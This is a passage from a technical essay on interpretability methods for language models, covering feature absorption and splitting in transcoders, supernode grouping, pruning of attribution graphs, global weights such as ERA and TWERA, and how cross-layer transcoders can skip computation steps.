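The grids revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. In one case, the researchers had labelled a latent "sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the examples, but the latent was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and 200 of those combine a 6 and a 9 in either order. As a detector of sums ending in 5, this latent would have perfect precision and a recall of at most 20%.

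The latent performs an earlier step, combining the two digits, and then activates latents for the sum. The mistaken label would merge these two steps into one. This error doesn't involve absorption, but the label was too broad and still fitted all the examples, which can also happen with absorption.

The node's neighbours could also have exposed this mistake. Suppose a latent reads the two numbers separately, so that its preactivation is $g(a) + h(b)$. Then

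$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If the latent fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, at least one of the terms on the right must also be above the threshold. The latent then also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model needs intermediate latents, such as the one for 6 and 9, before it can represent a sum. So a node that receives input only from the separate digits can't be a general "sum ends in 5" latent.

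They also had trouble telling whether a latent responded to only a few inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. A latent labelled "short" could therefore respond to more inputs than its examples suggest. Similarly, in Arora and colleagues' addition experiment, their system labelled one group of neurons "sums near 42", but the group was active for sums around 40 and around 140.

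Few concepts have a grid of 10,000 labelled cases, but some cover a finite list, such as the weekdays, the US states or the words in a model's vocabulary that start with S. An analyst can test a latent on every item in the list and use the result in the label.

### The "during" test

A true "say 'during'" latent would fire whenever the model was about to write that word. In Ameisen and colleagues' test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, no single latent fired on all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during".

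The result is good evidence of splitting, in which several latents each promote "during" in different contexts. If an analyst labels one of them "say 'during'", the label is too broad.

The published result, that no single latent covered all twelve prompts, could reflect either absorption or splitting. Suppose one latent fired on eleven of the prompts, and on the twelfth, which was about a war, a latent for wartime promoted "during" in its place. That would be absorption, whereas four latents covering three prompts each would be splitting. The loss of generality in larger CLTs is also consistent with both, since larger dictionaries tend to show more splitting and more absorption.

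Requiring a latent to fire on all twelve prompts is also a strict standard. A latent that fired on 95% of such prompts, with independent misses, would fire on all twelve only 54% of the time. Another possibility is that Claude 3.5 Haiku has no single "say 'during'" feature.

A table of which latents fire on which prompts would help separate these explanations, especially if it included each latent's contribution to the score for "during". In a case of absorption, a broad latent would fire on all but one or two prompts, and on those a latent for a narrower subject would make a similar contribution.

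### Supernodes

Researchers usually handle overly specific latents by merging them into a supernode. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so the researchers treat them as one unit.

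They call this supernode "Digital", although here it supplies a letter. In their simplified diagram, it connects directly to latents that promote a D in the right position, with no separate node for "starts with D". Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would a model that gets the letter directly from its representation of the word.

There is no fixed rule for forming a supernode. Depending on the claim they want to make, Ameisen and colleagues group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also include latents with several unrelated meanings if one of them is relevant. For example, their "Michael Jordan" supernode contains a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. They tried clustering latents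 automatically by decoder vectors and by edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed.

Grouping by outgoing edges gives an analyst a good chance of recognising an absorbing latent, because the "short" and "starts with S" latents both lead to nodes that promote S. Grouping by label would separate the two latents. The preference for members that promote one another could also separate them, because in the simple model of absorption the general latent's encoder subtracts the specific feature. An earlier latent that writes the "short" direction therefore has a negative edge to the general latent wherever the general latent still fires weakly.

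The choice of which supernode a latent belongs to changes the edge weights that a reader sees. The edge weight between two supernodes is a weighted average of the total input that each target node gets from the source group. Suppose a "say S" node gets 10% of its input from the "starts with S" latents and 30% from the "short" latent. The edge from the "starts with S" supernode to "say S" has a weight of 0.4 if the supernode includes the "short" latent and 0.1 if it doesn't.

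Neither choice is fully right, because an absorbing latent has two roles. Inside the "starts with S" group, its edges to nodes about size or length look like effects of the first letter. Outside the group, the first letter seems to matter less than it does. Because edges are linear in the decoder vector, the analyst can instead split the node:

$$d = (d \cdot p_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{out}} + r$$

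The first part carries the first letter and joins the general group, while the remainder $r$ keeps the label "short". The two parts' edges add up exactly to the original node's edges. For a CLT, the split needs a separate probe for each layer the latent writes to. This procedure is a derivation that nobody has tested on real graphs, and it depends on how accurate the probe is.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information. It also makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts, because different members of a group may be active on each prompt. For example, two graphs can both contain a "say 'during'" supernode but share no latents.

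Intervention results also depend on how latents are grouped. In the acronym graph, the supernode for promoting a D had six latents, while the one for promoting an A in second position had only one. Reversing the sign of that latent's activation had little effect on the output, but a reversal five times as strong changed it. The researchers attribute the weak result partly to the group's size. A general group that lacks its absorbing latents could look unimportant for the same reason.

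### Automated grouping

Grouping by hand takes an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt, according to Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Birardi's method, Arora and colleagues' ADAG and Patel and colleagues' annotation pipeline all automate this step, using different evidence:

| Method | Evidence for grouping | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Activations on several related prompts | CLT for Gemma 2 2B |
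| ADAG | Effects of input tokens on a unit, and of the unit on outputs | MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Language-model annotation | Written descriptions of each latent | Per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B |

None of these evaluations measured absorption, so we can only infer from each method's design whether it would place an absorbing latent with the general group. On a prompt where absorption is complete, the general latent has no node, so under all three methods there may be no general group for the absorbing latent to join.

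In **probe prompting**, a language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and the system records where each latent in the graph fires most strongly on each one. Fixed rules then assign each latent a role. If a latent peaks on the same word at least 80% of the time, with no other peak, the rules label it as a detector for that word. If it is in layer 7 or later and peaks mainly on function words such as "is", they label it as promoting an output. Other latents represent a broader concept or a relationship that spans the sentence. The system names latents that represent words or concepts after the content word on which they fire most strongly. It merges latents only if they have the same role and name.

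In the original tests on five prompts, latents grouped by probe prompting had more similar activation patterns than latents grouped by cosine similarity (0.76 against 0.13). This comparison favours probe prompting because it uses those patterns to form its groups. A later version of the paper has stronger evidence from interventions. For pairs of US states, Birardi suppressed the supernodes for one state, its capital and a city, and amplified those for the other state. The model then produced the second state's capital in about 31% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random latents matched in number and layer. Leaving out the city supernodes raised the rate to 44%. The best rates in other domains ranged from 67% for books to 7% for paintings.

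A group's label can misdescribe its effect on the model's output. Birardi steered the supernodes labelled as companies to try to make the model name Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, instead of the founder of Windows. The probability of "Rift", an Oculus product, rose to about 55%, while "Palmer" stayed near zero. Birardi's post hoc explanation is that these supernodes represented the product more than the company.

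Probe prompting would probably group an absorbing latent separately from the latent with the gap. It would classify the "short" latent as a detector for one word and name it "short". A "starts with S" latent peaks on many words, so the method would classify it as a concept and name it after one of them. The recorded activations could still show the gap if the prompt variations included several S words. Birardi suggests adding prompts that differ from the original in one small respect, which would work well here.

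**ADAG.** For each unit, Arora and colleagues compute an attribution profile made of two vectors. One contains the contribution of each input token to the unit's activation, and the other the unit's contribution to each of the most likely outputs. For two units on the same prompt, let $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ be the cosine similarities of these vectors, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

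$$q = \frac{2\,q_{\text{in}}\,q_{\text{out}}}{q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}}}$$

averaged over the prompts whose graphs contain both units. If no prompt does, the similarity is zero. A clustering algorithm then divides the units into a number of groups that the researchers choose.

With 64 groups, the results on questions about state capitals matched earlier manual work. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% for the question about Dallas. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7%, and removing a group that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. On the addition problem 18+24, however, removing or doubling any single group did not change the model's answer.

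Arora and colleagues' method would usually fail on transcoder latents with full absorption. In a set of prompts with one S word each, the "short" and "starts with S" latents never appear together, so their similarity is zero. The algorithm could still group them if both were similar to some third latent. A prompt with several S words might contain both, but they would respond to different tokens, which would keep their similarity low. For example, if $q_{\text{out}} = 0.9$ and $q_{\text{in}} = 0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Partial absorption is easier to handle, because both latents then fire on "short" and push the output towards S.

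**Language-model annotation.** Patel and colleagues' pipeline forms groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then merges, renames or drops groups. It costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 latents. The language model receives the prompt and the likely outputs but not the edges, layers or token positions.

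Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They gave a language model ten descriptions and asked it to pick the one that belonged to a given group. With the 100 most influential latents, it succeeded 83% of the time for the pipeline's groups and 67% for the human ones. Groups score higher on this test when their members have similar descriptions, so an analyst who correctly grouped "short" with "starts with S" because of their edges could score lower.

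A high score doesn't guarantee a useful grouping. The pipeline's groups from addition graphs scored 87% on the same test, but only 12 of 1,885 had names that described a step in the calculation. Most of the names referred to particular digits or other surface features of the prompt.

The pipeline did much better on 100 questions that required an intermediate state or country, such as Texas in a question about Dallas. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases, and human reviewers found relevant latents in two more. The remaining graph had none after pruning. For this kind of question, at least, absorption rarely removes every node for the intermediate concept, though a graph that still has one Texas latent may be missing others.

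The pipeline is the least likely of the three to group an absorbing latent correctly. Its instructions tell the language model to prefer specific names over general ones, take group names from the latents' descriptions, and break up groups named after word prefixes. The last rule would probably eliminate a "starts with S" group unless spelling was central to the prompt. These rules make most graphs easier to read, but an analyst studying spelling would have to change them.

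A latent's output effects are the best clue that it was left out of its group, whichever method formed the groups. An analyst could look for these effects by comparing Arora and colleagues' two vectors separately and across prompts. A "starts with S" latent on a prompt about "sun" and a "short" latent on a prompt about "short" should respond to different words but promote the same letter. Such pairs are candidates for absorption, and the decoder check can then measure how much of the general latent's contribution the specific latent carries.

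## Finding dependencies that the graph leaves out

An analyst can relabel or regroup nodes that are in the graph, but a fully absorbed general latent has no node. The dependency that should run through it appears under another latent instead, and the usual quality scores don't reflect this.

### One graph before and after absorption

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is 'The word "short" begins with the letter', and the model outputs "S". A latent near the output, "say S", promotes that answer. The table lists the incoming edges of "say S" for two transcoders trained on the same model. In the second transcoder, the "short" latent has fully absorbed the first-letter contribution.

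| Source of input to "say S" | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | 2.0 | no node |
| "short" | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| "prompt asks for a first letter" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error nodes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Preactivation of "say S" | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The totals match because an edge is linear in the source's decoder vector. The absorbing latent writes its own contribution plus the general one, so it sends "say S" what the general latent used to send. If it had absorbed only half the general contribution, each latent would send 1.0.

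The first graph shows a general rule in which the model detects that a word starts with S and gives that letter. The second looks like a memorised fact about one word. An analyst who trusted the second graph might predict that the model would fail on an invented word such as "snorp", although both graphs describe the same model.

Absorption also distorts the graph further upstream. Suppose that "starts with S" gets 60% of its input from an earlier latent for the spelling "sh-", 30% directly from the token embedding and 10% from error. The "short" latent gets 90% from the token embedding and 10% from error. With absorption, the path back from "say S" leads straight to the token "short" and bypasses the spelling computation. The "sh-" latent still fires, but its share of the influence on "say S" falls from $0.625 \times 0.6 = 0.375$ to zero, so pruning is likely to remove it even though it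 works correctly.

Error nodes supply 12.5% of the input to "say S" in both graphs. Suppose also that the "sh-" latent gets 10% of its input from error nodes and the latent for the request gets none. The completeness score for this part of the graph is then 0.90 with or without absorption. The replacement score, which is the share of influence that comes from tokens rather than error nodes, rises from 0.775 to about 0.81 with absorption because the shorter path includes less input from error nodes. An analyst who chose between these transcoders by replacement score would therefore pick the one with absorption.

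### What pruning can drop

Several latents may share the absorbed contribution. In the acronym graph, for example, three latents fired on the word "Digital", and each could carry part of the information about its first letter.

Suppose the nodes of a graph have a total influence of 10.0 on the output. One absorbing latent has 2.0, six other latents have 1.0 each, and eight have 0.25 each. At the usual 80% threshold, pruning keeps the absorbing latent and the six latents with 1.0 each, which add up to 8.0.

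If the 2.0 is instead divided equally among ten absorbing latents, each contributes 0.2. The six large latents and the eight with 0.25 reach the 8.0 threshold first, so pruning drops all ten. The graph still retains 80% of the total influence, as before, but it has lost the whole first-letter pathway. With an unequal division, pruning would drop only the smaller contributions.

A latent can also drop out before the graph is pruned for display. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes attributions only for the 7,500 most influential latent nodes and prunes afterwards, so loosening the display settings cannot bring back a latent that was excluded at the first step. If negative edges are set to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative to taking absolute values, a latent that acts only by suppressing others has no influence and disappears from the graph.

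Models often amplify the same information at several layers, and a graph built with per-layer transcoders needs a latent for each step. One missing latent can stop the analyst from tracing the path back any further, which Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this risk by representing the whole chain with one latent.

Because the edges are linear, an analyst can guard against missed dependencies by adding up contributions before pruning. For every latent active on "short", the analyst computes the contribution along the first-letter direction, $a_i\, d_i \cdot p_{\text{out}}$, and sums the results. Dividing the absorbed contribution among ten latents does not change this total. If the total is large but the pruned graph has no first-letter node, that is a reason to look at the unpruned graph.

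### Latents that matter because they are off

A missing node is hard to notice because a graph includes only active latents. Leaving out inactive latents keeps the graph small, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes those latents play no part in the model's response. The five-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues lists the same limitation. A graph can explain why a model gave one answer but not why it didn't give another, and it is still an open question how to find the important suppressing edges.

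The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines some questions. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person. In the graph, latents that fire on almost any conversation with the assistant activated a group of "can't answer" latents, so declining appears to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names added to the effect.

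When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". An ordinary graph for that answer would not normally include the "can't answer" latents, because they were inactive or much weaker. The researchers knew which latents to look for from the Batkin prompt, so they computed the inputs to those latents on the Jordan prompt. Latents for Michael Jordan activated others for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" latents.

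Interventions mostly agreed with this account. Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same latents on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name latents on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to answer, and most effects required strong interventions. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

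The same latents helped to explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. Several known-answer latents were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When it was asked the same question about a less famous researcher, none of these latents were active and the model declined without intervention.

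An absorbed latent resembles the "can't answer" latents on the Jordan prompt in one respect: its inputs explain why it is off. In the simple transcoder model, the general latent's encoder is $u_1 - \delta u_2$, so it responds positively to the first letter and negatively to the word "short". These are its inputs on three words under full absorption:

| Word | Input from the first letter | Input from the word's identity | Preactivation |
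|---|---|---|---|
| "storm" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| "short" | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| "table" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An analyst can distinguish "short" from "table" by the incoming edges but not by the preactivation alone, because on "short" a large positive input and a large negative one cancel out. These edges could also mislead the analyst, since a graph with the inactive latent added would show the word "short" suppressing "starts with S". In the "can't answer" case, the interventions suggest that the suppression is part of how the model works, but here it exists only because training gave the transcoder an encoder with a negative component. Distinguishing a mechanism in the model from an artifact of the transcoder requires tests on the original model.

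### Swapping one word

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the inactive latents by comparing two prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in many analyses. To check for absorption in the same way, the analyst replaces "short" with other S words, such as "storm" and "sand", and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. If "say S" fires for all of these words, but "starts with S" has a node for every word except "short", the "starts with S" latent probably has a gap on "short". A word such as "table" is a control, because neither latent should fire on it.

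The replacement words should have the same number of tokens as "short", and the model should answer correctly for all of them. Several words are needed because another latent might also have absorbed the general latent's contribution on "storm". If the general latent is off for every S word in the set, the comparison won't reveal the missing dependency.

However, two graphs always differ in many ways unrelated to the question. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) measured how large this problem can be by comparing CLT graphs before and after each of 500 edits to facts stored in Gemma 2 2B. Each edit replaced the model's answer to a factual prompt with a false one. By a simple test of presence, 94.4% of latent nodes counted as having appeared and 27.2% as having disappeared.

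Friedman and Song then used prompts about unedited facts to estimate how much activations change anyway. When they counted only changes larger than the 99th percentile of those changes, the shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%. These percentages don't apply to word swaps, because they come from comparing two versions of a model on one prompt, but the same kind of filter should. The analyst can measure how much activations vary without a gap by comparing pairs of S words on which the general latent fires normally, such as "storm" and "sand", and then look for larger changes between "short" and these words.

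Friedman and Song also traced influence to a single answer instead of averaging over several likely ones, which makes a node's influence comparable between graphs. This is easy with S words, because the answer is the same letter every time.

A sweep over many prompts gives a fuller picture than a pair. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI company Goodfire, traced one prompt in GPT-2 Small, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which a number above 11 would sensibly continue. The researchers selected influential latents from that graph and ran them on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years. One latent, number 461858, looked like a general detector of larger numbers but affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14. A graph for the year 1750 would have no node for it. This narrow range is more likely to reflect splitting than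 absorption, but a sweep over words starting with S would reveal a gap in the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest ablating active latents one at a time and looking for inactive ones that switch on, which doesn't require choosing the right pair in advance. In a per-layer transcoder, the "short" and "starts with S" latents of one layer read the same input and not each other's activations, so ablating "short" leaves "starts with S" off. To detect absorption, the ablation has to remove the "short" direction from the layer's input, for example by targeting an earlier latent that writes it. If the direction comes from the token embedding, ablating latents may never reveal the missing dependency.

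### Weights across prompts

Global weights, which describe connections over many prompts, might seem to avoid the problem of a latent that is off on one prompt. The simplest is the virtual weight, which for a source latent $i$ and a target latent $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_i \leq \ell < \ell_j} W_{\text{dec}}^{i,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{j} \Big\rangle$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers at which the two latents read. In the simple model, absorption leaves the general latent's decoder unchanged, so the virtual weight from "starts with S" to "say S" stays the same and still reflects the dependency that is missing from the graph for "short".

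That weight is hard to find among millions of misleading ones. All latents share the same residual stream, so two latents can have a large virtual weight between them by accident. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives these interference weights as the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to graphs of single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues checked connections on about 150 million tokens and found that many of the largest positive weights joined latents that never fired together.

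Interference also occurs in connections that don't involve a transcoder. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer and examined its direct connections between tokens. The largest weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying the virtual weight by a measure of how much the two latents fire together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's contribution over the tokens in a dataset, counting only those on which the target is active:

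$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Both measures carry gaps over into the global weights. Take 100 equal cases, each with a different S word. "Say S" fires at strength 1 in all of them, and the virtual weight from "starts with S" is 2.0. If the general latent also fires at strength 1 every time, ERA and TWERA are both 2.0. If specific latents absorb its contribution in 20 cases, it fires in only 80:

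$$V^{\text{ERA}} = \frac{80}{100} \times 2.0 = 1.6, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{80/100}{100/100} \times 2.0 = 1.6$$

The general latent loses a fifth of its weight, or 0.4. This is split among 20 absorbing latents with 0.02 each, so a list of the strongest connections would probably omit all of them. The loss depends on how often the absorbed words occur. If those 20 words made up 60% of the S words in the dataset, the general latent's weight would fall to 0.8.

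A suppressing connection can disappear completely from ERA and TWERA. Suppose a known-person latent fires at strength 1 on 50 of 100 prompts, a "can't answer" latent fires on the other 50, and the virtual weight between them is −3.0. The product of their activations is zero on every prompt, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. The more reliably one latent suppresses another, the weaker their connection appears. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem with filters based on latents firing together. The problem also affects the negative weight from an earlier "short" latent to "starts with S", a weight that could have alerted an analyst to the gap.

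Turner and colleagues avoid this by asking what the target would do without the connection. For a source with strength $s$ and a connection with weight $w$, they compute

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w)$$

where $f$ is the target's activation and $f_{\text{pre}}$ its preactivation. Suppose that on a prompt about a known person, other inputs give the "can't answer" latent 2.0 and the known-person latent gives it −3.0. Its preactivation is −1.0 and its activation is 0. Without the suppression, the preactivation would be 2.0. If this is above the threshold, $\Delta f$ is −2.0, whereas an estimate based only on active targets is zero.

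Turner and colleagues used this calculation for connections into transcoder latents in their one-layer model. For a latent that fires on newlines, some of the most important weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which helped keep the latent off on those tokens. Applied to absorption, the calculation should reveal the negative input from "short". It can miss suppression shared by several inputs, because removing only one may leave the latent below its threshold. Turner and colleagues also warn that their overall measure of a weight's effect does not scale easily to large models.

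TWERA is still useful for exploring. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues started from a general latent for harmful requests and followed TWERA weights back to latents for particular kinds of harm. If one of these specific latents had absorbed the general latent's contribution, it would connect directly to the refusal latents, and the general latent would look less important than it is. TWERA can also make a connection with a tiny virtual weight look strong, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) warns that TWERA values depend on the dataset, so it helps to check the virtual weight too. A large virtual weight with a low TWERA could be interference, but between a general latent and its expected target it could also mean that the graph is missing a dependency.

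### A procedure for recovering missing nodes

Researchers have published most of the tools for this procedure, but nobody has tested them together on absorption in transcoders.

1. **List the general latents that the prompt should activate.** For the first letter, these are the main latents from the absorption test. For other concepts, graphs of similar prompts are a good source. Chanin and colleagues' way of finding main latents is established for SAEs, while using it to list nodes missing from a graph is an inference.
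2. **Read their preactivations and incoming edges at the relevant token.** Large positive and negative inputs that cancel out suggest absorption or real suppression. Inputs that are all close to zero suggest that the latent doesn't respond to this word. Splitting a preactivation into its inputs is standard, but using the pattern to look for absorption is an inference. For early layers, Dunefsky and colleagues offer a quick first check, the de-embedding, which multiplies a latent's encoder by every token embedding in the vocabulary. They used it to recognise a latent for mostly Polish surnames. An S word with an unusually low score on the "starts with S" latent is a candidate for a gap.
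3. **Compare the prompt with several that differ by one word.** Contrasting prompts are published practice for suppressed latents, and Friedman and Song's filter is published for edited models. Applying either to absorption is an inference.
4. **Add the inactive latents to the graph by hand.** Ameisen and colleagues describe this for latents that an analyst already suspects. They point out that it gives up part of the method's main advantage, which is that the analyst needs no hypothesis in advance.

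Adding the node shows why the latent is off but doesn't restore its outgoing edges, which are zero because its activation is zero. In the worked example, the analyst might add the edge that "starts with S" would have had to "say S" if it had fired normally, with a weight of 2.0. The edge from "short" already includes that 2.0, so keeping both would count it twice and raise the preactivation of "say S" from 3.2 to 5.2. The analyst therefore has to move the 2.0 from "short" to "starts with S", using the same split of the decoder vector as for supernodes, and mark the new edge as hypothetical. This correction is also an inference, and it is only appropriate if tests on the original model show that the gap comes from the transcoder.

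## Checking whether a cross-layer transcoder has skipped a step

An analyst can recover an absorbed latent by comparing prompts, because it still fires on other prompts. But a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have no latent at all for a step that the original model takes, and comparing prompts won't reveal that gap. The step can go missing because a CLT latent writes to later layers as well as its own. Suppose a model computes feature B from feature A at an early layer, and feature C from B at a later one. A CLT latent that detects A can write both B and C. The later layer's output is then complete without a latent that reads B and writes C, so the CLT need not learn one. The graph shows A leading directly to C, although the model computes C from B.

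As with absorption, sparsity rewards one latent for doing another's work. The difference is in which latent goes silent:

| | Absorption | Skipped step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent latent | One for a more general concept | One for a later stage of the computation |
| Latent that does its work | One for a more specific concept | One that reads at an earlier layer |
| Inputs affected | Some of those the latent should cover | Possibly all of them |
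| Possible in a per-layer transcoder | Yes | No, because each latent writes to one layer only |

### A circuit with known steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose weights the researchers set by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. The answer is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. There are two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

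$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Layer 1 has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and both e and f are 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the pairs that differ, and i is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and a per-layer transcoder for comparison. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT never activated a latent in layer 1. Its average L0 of about 1.0 per layer came from about two active latents in layer 0 and none in layer 1.

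Only eight of the layer-0 latents were live, and they worked as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding values. A single latent can recognise a whole combination because it can weight all four inputs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen combinations.

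The per-layer transcoder kept both steps. Its layer-1 encoder read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the answer was true. A per-layer transcoder has to keep a latent active at the later layer, but that latent can still read from the wrong source. Here, it could have computed the answer from a, b, c and d, which the residual stream still carries at layer 1.

In the original model, cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the computation, which confirms that the second step is real. The CLT's latents read the inputs before e, f, g and h are computed, so a graph built from the CLT wrongly implies that erasing those four values between the layers would leave the answer unchanged.

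The shortcut needs unusually few latents in the toy model, and the researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in higher dimensions. With $n$ pairs of inputs, the two-step circuit needs $2n+1$ neurons, while a lookup table needs $2^n$ latents for the true cases alone. That is five neurons against four latents for two pairs, and 21 against 1,024 for ten. The table still activates only one latent on a true input, compared with $n+1$ for the two-step circuit, so a sparsity penalty favours the table as long as the dictionary is large enough to hold it.

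### Why extra decoders are almost free

In a TopK CLT, an active latent uses one slot however many layers it writes to. *Circuit Tracing* instead uses a sparsity penalty that depends on the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so writing equally to four layers is penalized at most twice as much as writing to one. Activating a separate latent at each later layer would use more slots or incur a larger penalty, and the training loss doesn't reward the CLT for following the model's own steps.

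Attention should limit the shortcut, because a CLT latent reads the residual stream at one token and one layer and can't use information that attention brings to that token in later layers. If a model computes "Texas" at the "Dallas" token, an early latent there could write "Texas" directly, but an early latent at the end of the prompt could do so only after attention had brought it information about Dallas. This is an inference from the architecture, since the toy model has no attention and the study did not examine attention layers.

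### Signs of skipping in language models

The researchers looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small. They trained JumpReLU CLTs and per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 latents and an L0 of around 12 to 15 in each layer. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly on one summed loss, so these could also have shifted activity between layers.

The CLT's L0 at layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar L0 across layers. This rules out the explanation that GPT-2's early layers need more latents. It doesn't show that the CLT skipped steps, because a CLT that represented each repeated feature once, at the layer where it first appears, would also have more active latents in early layers.

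The pattern is weaker in a larger model. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B, activity peaked in the middle layers, but layer 3 had 13.8 active latents per token, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest. They attribute this excess to the extra decoders, which add little penalty. Their JumpReLU CLT peaked at the same middle layer, with 28.5 active latents.

For Gemma 2 2B, the study compared attribution graphs from an existing CLT with graphs from Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. With $E_\ell$ for the positive edges from latents that read at layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ for the weight of an edge, the researchers calculated the share of the contribution to the top output that came from layers 0 to $n$:

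$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

where $L$ is the last layer. For the per-layer transcoders, $C(n)$ rose roughly in a straight line. For the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1, which would supply only 8% if all 26 layers contributed equally. The number of prompts is unclear. The study's text describes 60, divided equally among memorised passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet, but the caption to the results gives 45.

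This contrast probably overstates the amount of skipping. As Ameisen and colleagues note, an outgoing edge from a CLT latent combines the effects of all its decoders. A latent that reads at layer 1 and writes mostly at layer 20 counts here as a layer 1 latent. The two sets of transcoders also came from different training runs by different groups, so they differed in more than dictionary type.

CLT latents write mostly to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the share of each latent's squared decoder length that goes to layers after the one it reads, in open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The share was generally above 80% for latents that didn't resemble an individual MLP neuron, and about 50% for a group of neuron-like latents in late layers. Early latents can be expected to have a high share, since a latent that reads at the first of 26 layers and writes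 equally to all of them would have a share of 96%. CLTs therefore make heavy use of the decoders that allow skipping, but latents that only repeat a signal use those decoders too.

CLT graphs do not always depend on early layers. In Goodfire's graph for the prompt about a war that began in 1711, latent activity was densest in the later layers of GPT-2 Small, and the latent with the strongest influence on the answer "18" reads at layer 8 of 12. The CLT's account still differed from earlier work on the model's neurons, which found that they promoted years later than the starting year, whatever it was. The layer-8 latent mostly promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

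### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The study's most detailed case is a passage from the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell".

In the per-layer graph, two supernodes in the late layers combine to produce this answer. The first promotes forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The second fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. Inputs to the first supernode include latents for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, and direct connections from words specific to the MIT licence. The researchers interpret this as general grammar with a small memorised correction that selects the exact word.

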